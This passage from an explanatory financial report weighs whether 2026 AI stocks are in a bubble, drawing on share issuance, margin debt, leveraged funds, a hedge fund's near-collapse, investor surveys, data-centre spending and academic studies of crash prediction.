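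By June Lamont was more worried, though mainly about things other than share sales. *The economist who said 'no bubble' just sounded the alarm* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he had measured how much individual shares' monthly returns differed worldwide. The spread was 15.0% in April and 15.6% in May, about twice the average since 1995. It had been higher only in December 1999 and February 2000. Micron gained 87.8% in May alone. Analysts also expected the profits of S&P 500 companies to grow by 20.2% a year over the long term, more than the 18.6% they expected at the peak in 2000. Since 1985 their forecasts have averaged 13%, while actual growth has been about 7%. Lamont still gave no verdict, because the large price moves could also mean that investors were correctly working out which companies would profit from AI.

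In Goldman Sachs's July podcast, recorded in the weeks before Dalio's interview came out, Lamont and Ritter both said there was no wave of IPOs. Lamont did not think one giant listing was enough, because Saudi Aramco's in 2019 was also enormous and revealed little about the market. He also argued that large companies were still buying back shares, though this was no longer true of Alphabet. So when Dalio named share issuance as a trigger, Lamont, the economist who relies on it most, did not think it had happened yet.

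In November Lamont changed his mind and put the chance that the US market was in an AI bubble at 70%. He thought higher inflation-adjusted interest rates had strengthened the case for overvaluation, but he was not certain, because net issuance was positive but "not strongly positive" and the market was not absurdly expensive. A successful Anthropic IPO and a wave of smaller ones, at about five a week, would each make him surer. Anthropic's IPO had a shaky start but can count as a success by early December. The wave of smaller IPOs had not arrived, as the 106 listings by 19 November averaged little more than two a week.

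Lamont disagrees with how Dalio uses the signal for timing. He says that issuance waves can last for years, as they did in Japan and in the US in the 1990s, and that they mark the beginning of a bubble more than its end. Ritter is more sceptical. He agrees that heavy issuance has tended to come before low returns, but says that, like most indicators, it works "about 52% of the time".

### Selling shares to pay for data centres

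Companies may also sell shares because they need the money. Developing AI models and building data centres costs more than even Alphabet and Meta can cover from their spare profits, and Anthropic and SpaceX have no profits to use. If the projects are good, the profits they add can offset the dilution, so existing shares need not lose value. In November, Lamont was asked whether companies were selling because prices were too high or because they had to finance construction. He said he was not sure and that it could be both.

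He accepts that AI will transform the economy but doubts that this will help people who buy the new shares. Railway companies in Britain and the US sold huge amounts of stock in the nineteenth century to build something useful, and their shareholders mostly did badly. The companies that list during a boom also may not be the ones that profit from the technology, as with Google, which went public in 2004, after the dot-com boom had ended.

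Alphabet's share sales are more informative than Anthropic's because a young company with large losses has little choice but to sell shares, whatever the price. Alphabet is very profitable, can borrow cheaply and was recently buying its own shares. Its decision to sell suggests its managers think the price is at least good, though they may just want to avoid too much debt.

Companies were also selling large amounts of bonds. In July, Lamont saw it as a good sign for shareholders that the big technology companies were borrowing while buying back stock, since this implied that shares were cheap compared with bonds. He added that if companies started selling both shares and bonds, the businesses as a whole might be overpriced. According to his own figures, the largest companies were selling both in November.

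Strategists at TD Securities think that if companies finance more AI spending with stock instead of bonds, pressure on long-term Treasury yields could ease, because fewer corporate bonds would compete for the same buyers. Dalio's account overlooks this effect, which would make his two triggers partly offset each other.

Insiders' sales of their own shares should eventually help distinguish between the two explanations. A company may sell shares to pay for data centres, but executives who sell their own shares keep the money. The SpaceX and Anthropic IPOs included almost no such sales. Some insiders will sell for ordinary reasons, such as paying taxes or buying a house, so only unusually heavy selling would support Lamont's view that the smart money thinks prices are too high.

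## New buyers, borrowing, optimism and investment spending in 2026

Besides price and assumed growth, Dalio's gauge measures new buyers, leverage, optimism and forward purchases. Public data from mid-2026 suggest that leverage and forward purchases were higher than in February 2021, when Bridgewater described the gauge, and that there were probably fewer new buyers. Optimism is harder to judge because many professional investors feared an AI bubble while keeping almost all their money invested.

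### Small investors and fund flows

The new-buyer measure had the highest reading of the six in February 2021. There is no public count of first-time share buyers for 2026, so outsiders can only look at small investors' overall activity.

Small investors' share of trading is hard to measure. US brokers send most small investors' orders to trading firms outside the stock exchanges, so the off-exchange share of trading is a rough guide. It was 50.5% in August 2026, almost the same as a year earlier, according to *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2026) from SIFMA, the trade association for US brokers and investment banks. But large institutions also trade off exchange, so a decline in their trading could hide an increase in small investors'.

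Small investors seemed cautious, judging by their holdings. *The Way You Make Me Feel* (Sonders and Gordon, 2026), written for the broker Charles Schwab on 5 August, cites Vanda Research figures showing that small investors had cut back sharply on shares over several months, while mutual funds and computer-driven funds had not. A year earlier it had been roughly the other way round.

Sonders and Gordon found that four-week flows into equity exchange-traded funds had been positive, with brief exceptions, for about two years, and that investors had bought when prices fell. These inflows don't necessarily come from new buyers, because institutions also use the funds and some investors may be moving savings from mutual funds.

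Households also held close to a record share of their financial assets in stocks in March 2026, slightly more than at the peak in 2000. This is weak evidence of new buying, because the share rises when stock prices rise. A household with $50 in stocks and $50 in bonds and cash goes from 50% to 60% in stocks if stock prices rise 50%, without buying anything.

The small investors who did buy in July took large risks. Apex Fintech Solutions, which handles trades for other firms' investing apps, reported that its clients bought AI and chip stocks after the price fall, with more leverage than at any time in the previous two years. A triple-leveraged fund attracted more net buying than any single share, which fits Dalio's description of unsophisticated investors "crapshooting" with such funds. Apex's data cover only one platform, but they are compatible with Vanda's figures if fewer people were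 buying and those who did took more risk.

### Margin debt

Margin debt, the money customers owe their brokers, reached a record $1.502 trillion in June 2026, according to FINRA's *Margin Statistics*.

| Month in 2026 | Margin debt | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| June | $1.50 trillion | +49% |
| July | $1.42 trillion | +39% |
| August | $1.45 trillion | +37% |
| September | $1.48 trillion | +31% |
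| October | $1.45 trillion | +22% |

The S&P 500 rose by 19% in the year to August, so borrowing grew about twice as fast as share prices. Cash in customers' brokerage accounts equaled 38% of margin debt in June 2025 and 29% a year later. This ratio fits Dalio's argument about wealth and money better than his national totals do, because a customer with spare cash can meet a margin call without selling shares.

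Continuum Economics' *Margin Call* puts June's margin debt at about 4.6% of US GDP, a ratio that Sonders and Gordon report was a record. Relative to the value of US shares, the debt looks much smaller, at 1.5% according to Continuum Economics or 2.1% based on UBS's estimate that all US shares are worth $72 trillion.

Comparing investors' debt with market value is more reassuring, but it can mislead in a boom because the shares are also the collateral. Suppose investors owe $2 on shares worth $100, and both amounts double. The ratio is still 2%. If prices then fall back to where they started, investors owe $4 on shares worth $100.

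Margin debt fell by $85 billion in July, when chip stocks dropped. If investors had repaid the whole $85 billion by selling shares, and each dollar of sales lowered the market's value by $5, as Gabaix and Koijen estimate, the market would have lost about $425 billion, or 0.6%. Forced selling on this scale can badly damage a few crowded stocks but is too small to bring down the whole market by itself.

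Today's borrowers can also survive a much larger fall in stock prices than borrowers in 1929 could, because they must put down half the purchase price instead of a tenth.

Margin debt is a good substitute for part of Bridgewater's leverage measure, but it leaves out options, borrowing inside leveraged funds, and swaps, which let a hedge fund gain or lose as if it owned a share. Continuum Economics built an index from the size of margin debt relative to the economy, how far it was above trend and how long it had stayed there. The index's June reading was in the top tenth of its history. Bridgewater's broader measure had very probably risen far above its low reading of early 2024.

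### Funds that multiply daily moves

A leveraged fund borrows on its investors' behalf and has to adjust the loan every day. For example, a fund that promises twice the daily return of an index takes $100 from investors, borrows another $100, and owns $200 of shares. If the index falls 10% on the first day and rises 11.1% on the second, it is back at its starting level.

| | Index | Shares owned before trading | Investors' money | Shares the fund needs | Trade |
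|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | $200 | $100 | $200 | none |
| Day 1 | 90 | $180 | $80 | $160 | sells $20 |
| Day 2 | 100 | $177.78 | $97.78 | $195.56 | buys $17.78 |

The index has lost nothing, but the fund has lost 2.2%. The fund had to sell shares after the first day because its $180 of shares was more than twice its remaining $80, so it owned fewer shares when the price recovered. A triple-leveraged fund would have sold $60 of shares on the first day and ended the second with $93.33.

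Reversals cause this loss. If the index instead fell 10% on both days, it would be down 19% and the double fund 36%, slightly less than twice as much. A long-term holder therefore loses the most this way when prices swing widely but end up near where they started, as chip stocks often do.

The daily adjustment also matters to other investors, because these funds sell after a fall, whatever their managers think of the shares. For every $10 billion that investors hold in double funds, a 10% drop in the index leads to $2 billion of sales, mostly near the end of the day. Inverse funds, which rise when the index falls, add to the selling. An inverse fund with $100 starts with a $100 short position. After a 10% fall, the fund is worth $110 but its short position is only $90, so it must short another $20 of shares, the same amount that a double fund starting with $100 would sell.

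Ned Davis Research's index tracks the ratio of assets in leveraged funds that bet on rising US shares to assets in inverse funds. Sonders and Gordon report that it went from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism in two weeks of July. The index is a poor substitute for Bridgewater's measure because it compares the ratio only with the previous 63 trading days, so it can't show whether these funds were large by historical standards. The ratio also falls when share prices do, even if nobody buys or sells either fund. After a 10% drop in prices, a fund with double leverage has lost 20% and an inverse fund has gained 10%, which lowers the ratio by 27%.

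Options trading was busy but not growing unusually fast. SIFMA counts an average of 65.7 million contracts a day in August 2026, 12.6% more than a year earlier. Of these, 60.1 million were on single shares and funds. The total includes both the call options that worried Bridgewater in 2021 and put options, which cautious investors buy as insurance against a fall in share prices, so it doesn't measure how much of the growth was speculation.

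### The near-collapse of Situational Awareness

In late July 2026 borrowing almost destroyed Situational Awareness, a large hedge fund that had bet on AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had launched it in 2024. On 30 July, the day Dalio's podcast came out, he told investors in a letter seen by Reuters that the portfolio had lost 67% that month. The fund had sold most of its listed shares to Ken Griffin's firm Citadel that week and no longer had any leverage (Sen and Saini, 2026).

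*The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) gives more detail, largely from the Wall Street Journal. The fund had concentrated on memory chips and data centres. Traders had become nervous about AI spending that was not yet paying off, and shares such as SK hynix and SanDisk fell by 30%. Rivals worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, expecting it would have to sell. Its banks demanded more collateral, and the fund sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further. Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability".

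Reports that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own probably describe the end of July rather than the beginning. A fund that started the month with $3 of debt per dollar of its own would have lost everything if its shares fell 25%. Suppose instead that it started with $100 of its own and $100 of debt. If its $200 of shares fell by a third, it would have $133 of shares and $33 of its own money, a loss of 67%, and it would owe $3 for each dollar it had left. The real portfolio was more complicated, since it included short positions and a private stake in Anthropic, but the example shows how a moderately indebted fund can become heavily indebted without borrowing more.

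According to the letter, the fund was still up 80% for the year at the end of July. So $100 invested in January would have grown to about $545 by the end of June, then fallen to $180 a month later. Anyone who invested in June, after seeing those gains, lost two thirds of their money.

This was a small version of Dalio's chain of forced sales, but falling prices set it off without either of his two triggers. The episode also supports his point about cash, because Citadel had cash when the fund needed it and bought the shares at more than 10% below their market price.

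The damage to other investors was large but contained. Fortune (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the trading firm Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade, as the fund's troubles pushed prices down. The S&P 500 barely fell that month. The fund was able to find a single buyer for most of its concentrated portfolio, but several funds selling the same shares in the same week might not have.

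The fund recovered a little after losing two thirds of its portfolio in a month. It was down 65% for the third quarter but still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports that by November Aschenbrenner was exploring a relaunch that would include leveraged trading again.

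### What fund managers said about a bubble

The best-known survey of professional investors is Bank of America's, which asks around 200 fund managers about markets every month. Jones reports in *Fund managers remain bullish despite bubble fears and overvalued markets* that 53% of them said AI stocks were in a bubble in November 2025, compared with 54% in October. That change is well within the margin of error, which is about seven points for a sample of this size even if the managers are typical of their profession. In November the managers were also more optimistic than at any time since February, and held only 3.7% of their portfolios in cash.

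In June 2026, the bank changed its question and asked 198 managers with $540 billion between them what stage AI stocks had reached. Dew (2026), in *AI bubble fears skyrocket 400% for fund managers*, reports that 56% chose "boom" and 21% "euphoria", which the survey defined as a danger zone for prices relative to value. Another 9% thought it was time to start taking profits. These results don't show that belief in a bubble fell from 53% to 21%, because somebody who answered "bubble" in November might well have chosen "boom" in June.

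In answer to a separate question, only 5% of respondents in April 2026 named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, meaning an unlikely event that would do great harm. The summer and autumn answers come from Dew, Masoni (2026), Jones (2026), in *Investors shrug off AI fears and turn bullish in August*, and EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026). The cash figure for November comes from *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

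| Survey in 2026 | AI bubble is the biggest tail risk | Cash in portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| June | 28% | 4.1% |
| July | 45% | 3.6% |
| August | 32% | 3.5% |
| November | 34% | 3.6% |

In July, fear of a bubble jumped while managers were investing more of their cash. The two are compatible because a manager may think AI stocks are too expensive and still expect them to rise for another year. Lamont looks for this combination of beliefs in his test for bubbles.

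Managers also have a professional reason to own shares they distrust, because clients compare their returns with an index. Information technology returned 22.9% in the first eight months of 2026 and made up 37.9% of the S&P 500 by the end of August, according to SIFMA. A manager who owned everything in the index except that sector would have earned about 8%, compared with 13.1% for the whole index. Managers who trail the index like that for a few years can lose their jobs, even if the bubble eventually bursts.

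Another weakness of the tail-risk question is that managers rank their fears rather than estimate how likely each one is, so the answer changes when something else becomes more frightening. In August, 27% of managers were most afraid of a disorderly rise in bond yields, so the 13-point fall since July in the share naming an AI bubble doesn't necessarily mean that managers had become less worried about AI.

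A majority saying "bubble" is therefore not a clear sign of either caution or optimism. By Dalio's reasoning, what investors have done with their money matters more, and by that standard managers were very bullish in the summer of 2026. Jones reports that managers' cash level in August was the sixth-lowest since the survey began in 1998. The share of managers holding more stocks than their benchmark exceeded the share holding fewer by 56 percentage points, the widest gap since November 2021. The bank's Bull & Bear Indicator, which runs from 0 to 10, stood at 9.4 in July, according to Newsquawk's *BofA's July Global Fund Manager Survey says sentiment has turned bullish*.

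Many traders read such numbers as a warning. investingLive (2026) describes the survey as a contrarian indicator, because prices can move sharply when investors exit a position that everybody shares. In early July, a record 82% of managers named owning chip stocks as the market's most crowded trade, and chip stocks then had their worst month since 2002. The survey was a good warning about the risk, although the figure had already been 80% in June and was still 53% in August.

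Individual investors sounded much gloomier than professionals. At the end of July, more respondents to the American Association of Individual Investors' weekly poll expected shares to fall than to rise. Sonders and Gordon note that the association's members had nevertheless raised their stock holdings close to the highs of 2018 and 2021. Composite indicators were also mixed. Ned Davis Research's sentiment poll had shown extreme optimism since mid-April, while SentimenTrader's model was far from showing euphoria, possibly because it includes petrol prices, which the war had raised.

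These surveys are a fair substitute for the opinion part of Bridgewater's measure. Small investors supplied most of the excitement in February 2021, whereas professionals were the enthusiastic group in 2026. Still, the 2026 reading could easily have been as high as the one in 2021.

### Spending on data centres and computing

Forward purchases were the weakest part of the gauge in February 2021 but probably among the strongest in 2026. Alphabet spent about $91 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, Amazon about $130 billion and Meta about $72 billion. In early 2026, when they reported those results, Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, Amazon about $200 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Their combined planned spending was roughly 70% higher than what they spent in 2025.

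Capital spending closely matches what Bridgewater uses, although these are only three companies. The boom is also visible in broader data. SIFMA found that capital spending by S&P 500 companies was growing faster than depreciation, which means they were adding equipment faster than old equipment was wearing out.

Contracts for future computing power are even closer to Dalio's original idea of a buyer who stockpiles because prices may rise. In late 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon over several years. SIFMA singles out off-take agreements as a potential concern. A customer who signs one promises to buy goods or resources before anyone has produced them, and must pay even if it no longer needs them. Accounting rules don't always require companies to show such promises on their balance sheets, so a company can owe much more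 than its reported debt.

A customer that has contracted for computing in advance has secured scarce capacity at a known price if demand for AI keeps growing. If demand disappoints, either the customer is stuck with computing it can't use, or the supplier is left with a data centre and a customer that can't pay. Heavy forward buying counts as a sign of excess on the gauge in either case. That is a reasonable assumption for a bubble indicator, but the gauge would give the same reading for a boom that later proved justified.

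Investors were already uneasy about the spending in 2025. In Bank of America's November survey, the share of fund managers who thought companies were investing too much was 20 percentage points larger than the share who thought they were investing too little. It was the first time since August 2005 that more managers saw overinvestment than underinvestment (Fortune, 2025). By February 2026, the share who saw overinvestment had reached a record of nearly a third (Cingari, 2026).

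SIFMA is less worried. It finds that the typical technology company's cash flow after capital spending was 14.7 times its interest bill in June. To calculate this ratio, SIFMA adds interest back to operating cash flow, subtracts capital spending and divides the result by interest. A company with $100 of operating cash flow, $60 of capital spending and $4 of interest has a ratio of 11. If it raises its capital spending to $100, the ratio falls to 1.

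This figure leaves out most of the companies that are spending the most. Of the four big data-centre builders whose bond sales SIFMA lists (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), only Oracle is in the technology sector. The sector also includes Nvidia, Micron and other suppliers, but much of their cash comes from the builders' spending, so their strong cash flow doesn't show that the builders can afford to keep buying.

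By November, fund managers had begun to doubt that the spending would continue. In August, 71% expected none of the largest data-centre operators to cut capital spending that year. In November, 52% expected at least one to announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006*. The percentage of managers holding more technology stocks than their benchmark, minus the percentage holding fewer, fell from 37% to 12% in a month.

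A cut in spending would lower the gauge's reading for forward purchases and therefore its overall reading. It would also reduce revenue for the chip makers whose profits support the market. The gauge could then show a smaller bubble just as AI stocks lost the earnings that had made them look reasonably priced.

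## Whether such signals have predicted crashes

Crashes have been more likely when some of Dalio's signals were present, but none of the signals has predicted when a crash would happen. The best evidence comes from studies that count every boom, including those that did not end in a crash. These studies support forecasts of low returns over ten years much more strongly than forecasts of an imminent collapse in prices.

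### After an industry's shares have doubled

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested Eugene Fama's claim that nobody can identify a bubble in advance. In US data from 1926 to 2014, they found 40 run-ups in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. After 21 of these run-ups, the industry's shares fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years, which is the study's definition of a crash. Across all two-year periods, with or without a run-up, industries crashed only 14% of the time.

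The risk increased with the size of the run-up:

| Minimum rise in two years | Run-ups | Crashed within two years | Beat Treasury bills by 40% over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% |

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns after a doubling. The 40 industries returned an average of 7% over the next year and 0% over two years, about the same as the market. The industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years, but the others gained 46%.

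Even when a crash came, the peak was hard to time. In the 21 crashes, shares rose another 30% on average after the run-up met the study's definition, peaking about six months later. Computer hardware met it in March 1999, and its shares more than doubled before peaking 17 months later. Greenwood and colleagues also tested selling only when other warning signs were present. This improved returns over two years, but over one year they found it virtually impossible to do better than holding the shares.

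Share issuance was one of those warning signs. In the run-ups that crashed, 34% of the industry's companies had gone public or increased their number of shares by at least 5% in the past year, compared with 22% in the run-ups that did not crash. The CAPE of the whole market averaged 25 before the crashes and 19 in the other cases. Crashes were more likely when prices had risen suddenly, when volatility was increasing and when newer companies had gained more than older ones. Trading volume and sales growth did not help tell the two groups apart.

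The signals for 2026 are mixed. Advisor Perspectives (2026) put the CAPE at 41 in August, far above the average before the crashes. But the issuance measure is based on how many companies sell shares rather than how much they raise, so a few very large sales by SpaceX, Anthropic and Alphabet would hardly affect it.

The study's main weakness is the small number of separate events. Eight of the 21 crashes came from just two booms, with four industries from the late 1920s and four from the dot-com years. Greenwood and colleagues also tested eleven features, so some would probably look useful by chance. Share issuance is still statistically significant after a lenient correction for this, but not after a strict one. Outside the US, about half of 107 run-ups crashed, compared with a normal rate of 24%. More companies had issued shares in the run-ups that crashed than in those that didn't, but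 the difference was small enough to be chance.

### Why most national booms did not end in a crash

Goetzmann's *Bubble Investing* (2015) seems to contradict these results. Goetzmann used annual returns for 42 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014, according to NBER's *Market Bubbles* (2016). In 72 cases, a market at least doubled in a single year. The next year, six of the 72 doubled again, and only three (Argentina, Austria and Poland) lost half their value or more. After five years, 15% had lost more than half their value from the end of the boom year, while 27% had at least doubled again.

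Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a crash. If an index doubles from 100 to 200, rises to 260 and then falls to 150, Greenwood and colleagues would count a crash because it has lost 42% from its peak, while Goetzmann would not because it is only 25% below the doubled level of 200.

Greenwood and colleagues list returns for each industry, so Goetzmann's stricter rule can be applied to their data. Two of the 40 industries lost at least half their value in the year after the run-up. That is 5%, close to the 4% in Goetzmann's study. Over two years, eight industries, or 20%, lost that much.

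A whole market is also less volatile than a single industry, because some industries hold up when others collapse. Dalio's warning about AI stocks is therefore closer to the case Greenwood and colleagues studied, while the position of someone who owns a broad index fund is closer to the one Goetzmann studied.

Goetzmann also found that crashes were more common after booms, although most booms did not end in one. A market was about twice as likely as usual to halve in the year after it doubled, and more than twice as likely to be down by half five years later.

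*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) gives figures closer to the situation in 2026. The S&P 500 rose by about two thirds in the three years to June 2026. Since 1792, US share prices had risen at least 50% in 394 overlapping three-year periods. Prices gained another 50% within five years in 144 of these cases, and lost the whole earlier gain in 50. Because the periods overlap, long booms are counted many times, and the number of separate events is much smaller. Prices doubled in only 65 periods, ten of which were followed by a full reversal.

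Goetzmann and colleagues also repeated the industry study with data up to 2024 and with a separate set from 1871 to 1938. Average returns after a boom were again unremarkable, and crashes were again more frequent than usual. When they measured returns relative to the market, further booms were more frequent too. They concluded that industries are just more volatile after a boom. Greenwood and colleagues had found no such increase in large gains. This disagreement matters to investors because a higher risk of a crash is easier to accept if the chance of a large gain also rises.

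State Street Associates, a research firm, turned the work of Greenwood and colleagues into regular forecasts for the US market. In June 2024 it put the chance of a 40% fall within two years at 18%, according to investingLive's *Probability of a US stock market crash is below-average* (2024). Its average forecast over the previous five years was 26%. No such fall happened between mid-2019 and mid-2026, but this does not refute the forecasts, because even with a 26% chance in every two-year period, seven years would pass without a crash about one time in three.

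### High valuations and the next ten years

The standard study of valuation is *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*, which John Campbell of Harvard and Robert Shiller published in 1998 and updated in 2001. They began by observing that an unusually high valuation ratio must eventually fall if its average is stable. If shares cost 40 times their average earnings and the normal multiple is 20, then for the ratio to return to normal, earnings must double, the price must halve, or some combination of the two must happen.

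Campbell and Shiller found that in US data going back to 1871, valuation ratios were poor at forecasting growth in earnings or dividends and better at forecasting changes in share prices. If investors set prices sensibly, the ratios should mostly forecast profits, with high prices coming before fast growth.

In 1998 Campbell and Shiller warned that inflation-adjusted share prices would probably fall substantially over the next ten years. Whether they were right depends on the starting date. In Shiller's data, inflation-adjusted US share prices rose by nearly half in the ten years from January 1997 and fell by nearly half in the ten years from January 1999, although the CAPE was very high on both dates.

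The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Data since 1871 contain only about fifteen separate decades. Most studies use overlapping decades, such as 1950 to 1960 and 1951 to 1961, which share nine years of returns. In *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* (2008), Jacob Boudoukh, Matthew Richardson and Robert Whitelaw showed that this overlap can make a useless predictor seem better as the horizon lengthens. Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal (2008) tested many popular predictors, including valuation ratios, using only data that investors had at the time. Most predicted returns less accurately than the historical average.

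Jeremy Siegel of the Wharton School makes an accounting objection similar to Palazzo's. In *The Shiller CAPE Ratio* (2016), he argues that companies must now deduct many losses on assets they still own but usually can't add the gains. He found that profits from the national accounts gave better and less pessimistic forecasts. The objection was less convincing in 2026 because Alphabet and Amazon reported huge investment gains.

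Low interest rates are another possible reason for a high CAPE. They would explain why it can stay high for decades without a crash, but they don't improve the outlook for returns, since investors who pay more for shares because bonds yield little are accepting a low return. This explanation also fits late 2026 poorly, because Treasury yields were high even after inflation.

A forecast of low returns is little help in predicting when prices will fall, or whether they will fall at all. Suppose the CAPE drops from 41 to 25 over ten years while average earnings grow by 5% a year. Earnings end up 63% higher and the ratio 39% lower, so the share price ends almost where it started. The price may have barely moved, or it may have risen by half in three years and then lost a third in six months. Both paths give the same ten-year return, but only the second includes a crash, and there is no way to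 tell from the starting CAPE which one will follow.

### Share sales and later returns

In *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000), Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler calculated new stock as a percentage of the total value of stock and bonds that US companies sold each year. In both halves of the period from 1928 to 1997, a high percentage tended to come before a year of poor stock returns. Sometimes it predicted that stocks would lose money. Baker and Wurgler saw these predicted losses as evidence of mispricing, since nobody should want to hold a risky asset that they expect to lose money.

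Alexander Butler, Gustavo Grullon and James Weston replied in *Can Managers Forecast Aggregate Market Returns?* (2005) that companies could produce this pattern without any foresight, simply by selling more shares when prices are higher. Suppose a share starts at $100 and is equally likely to rise or fall by $10 each year, and companies sell more shares in whichever year starts with the higher price.

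| Price at the start, after one year and after two | Year with more share sales | What the record seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| $100, $110, $120 | second | nothing, since the price rose in both years |
| $100, $110, $100 | second | a fall after heavy sales |
| $100, $90, $100 | first | a fall after heavy sales |
| $100, $90, $80 | first | nothing, since the price fell in both years |

Companies appear to have timed the market well in half of these histories and badly in none, even though the price moved at random. Economists call this pseudo market timing.

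The bias is large in a two-year history but shrinks as the history gets longer. Baker, Ryan Taliaferro and Wurgler answered the criticism in 2006 by simulating histories similar to the real one, and found the bias much too small to explain the original result. This seems to settle the narrow statistical question in their favour.

It isn't settled why issuance predicts low returns. In a study of individual companies, Butler, Grullon, Weston and Jess Cornaggia (2011) found that the total amount a company raised predicted its returns, while the split between shares and bonds did not. They concluded that companies raise the money to invest, and that they invest more when investors require lower returns. On this view, the share sales of 2026 would still be a reason to expect low returns, but not because managers know that their shares are overpriced.

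Baker and Wurgler's measure may also have missed much of what was unusual about 2026. Technology companies were selling huge amounts of bonds as well as shares, and bond sales lower the equity share. Their study also forecasts the average return over the next year rather than crashes.

### Interest rates and the size of a bubble

The evidence on interest rates is the least favourable to Dalio. In *The Effects of Monetary Policy on Stock Market Bubbles* (2015), Jordi Galí and Luca Gambetti used US data from 1960 to 2011 to estimate how share prices responded when the Fed raised its rate by more than economic conditions could explain. They found long periods in which such a rise eventually left share prices higher.

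If a $100 share is worth $80 for its future dividends, the other $20 is a bubble. The $20 earns no dividends, so buyers will pay for it only if they expect it to grow as fast as their required return. At a required return of 7%, it must grow to $21.40 in a year, and at 8% to $21.60. A higher interest rate lowers the $80, but the bubble must grow faster if it survives.

Galí and Gambetti's estimates assume that the Fed does not respond to share prices within the same quarter. If it sometimes does, a rate rise caused by a booming market may appear in the estimates as a cause of the boom. The theory also assumes that buyers correctly calculate a bubble's future growth, which is hard to reconcile with Dalio's description of buyers who don't check prices at all.

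Other research finds the more familiar pattern, in which share prices move in the opposite direction to interest rates, but the effect is small. Ben Bernanke and Kenneth Kuttner (2005) estimated that a surprise quarter-point rate cut raised share prices by about 1% that day. If surprise increases have an equal and opposite effect, even an increase of a full percentage point would lower prices by only about 4%.

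Both studies estimate how the market responds in general, so neither directly tests Dalio's mechanism, which is forced selling by owners who have borrowed heavily. Estimating the effect of such selling would require data on many rate rises in heavily indebted markets, and very little such data exists.

### Tests for explosive prices in AI stocks

Statisticians have also looked for bubbles in the way prices move. The usual test estimates this equation, here in simplified form:

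change in y = α + β × previous y + random noise

In the equation, y may be a share's price or its price-to-dividend ratio. In an ordinary market, β is zero or negative. If β is above zero, each rise makes the next one larger, which statisticians call explosive growth. With a β of 0.02 and an α of zero, a ratio of 50 would tend to rise by 1 in the next month, and a ratio of 100 by 2. The best-known version is PSY, named after Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu. It repeats the calculation over many periods to find when explosive growth began and ended.

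Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, applied PSY to the Nasdaq and the Magnificent Seven and found bubbles in the index and in every company except Apple between December 2022 and January 2025. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), again reports clear signs of a bubble in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

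Two other studies from 2026 suggest that tests like these signal bubbles too often. In one of them, *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) point out that older tests assume steady volatility, while AI stocks alternate between calm and turbulent periods. An older test related to PSY found explosive growth in 11 of 12 large technology and chip companies between 2022 and 2026. A version that allows for changing volatility found it in six, including ongoing episodes that began in September 2025 for the chip maker TSMC and in October 2025 for Alphabet and Micron. The same version found no episodes in the Nasdaq index from 2020 to 2026.

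Sarkar and Wells set even the stricter test to signal a bubble 10% of the time when there is none, so it would be expected to raise about one false alarm among 12 companies. It also provides little information about crashes, because a bubble "collapses" in this kind of test when price growth stops being explosive, even if the price doesn't fall much. The test dates the end of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, but that November the shares reached $147, about eight times their price in January 2023.

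*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic criticism. When a major technology spreads, expected profits may grow explosively for a while, and sensible prices will too. In simulated markets with such a technology but no bubble, PSY raised a false alarm in 93% to 100% of cases, when the rate should have been 5%.

They then estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with productivity, investment in information technology and patents from 2006 to 2019, and tested for explosive growth only in the part of later prices that these factors could not explain. They found none in the index between 2020 and 2025. On average, the technology figures implied a Nasdaq about 20% higher than its actual level. Among the Magnificent Seven, only Tesla and Apple still showed explosive growth. A similar adjustment for the dot-com boom still showed a bubble from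 December 1999 to March 2000, but several variants of the test did not.

This is the best statistical case against an AI bubble, but if high share prices encourage companies to build too many data centres, the test treats the extra investment as a reason for high prices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say their result limits how large a bubble could be but doesn't prove that none exists. Their data also end in December 2025, before most of the events that worried Dalio in 2026.

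Testing price-earnings ratios has a similar weakness. According to Wade's *The AI Installation Bubble*, the asset manager Amundi compared AI stocks with the rest of the S&P 500 and found no explosive growth in their price-earnings ratios. But such a test would miss the earnings bubble that Berezin describes. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the general limitation that explosive prices can reflect explosive growth in the underlying business.

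A share price can also crash without a bubble. Suppose a share will be worth $200 if AI pays off and $40 if it doesn't, with equal odds. A price of $120 is then reasonable, but bad news could cut it by two thirds. According to Wealth Professional's *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?*, researchers at the European Central Bank concluded that AI stocks carry a real risk of a crash whether or not investors are pricing them rationally.

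### Bullish forecasts and talk of a bubble

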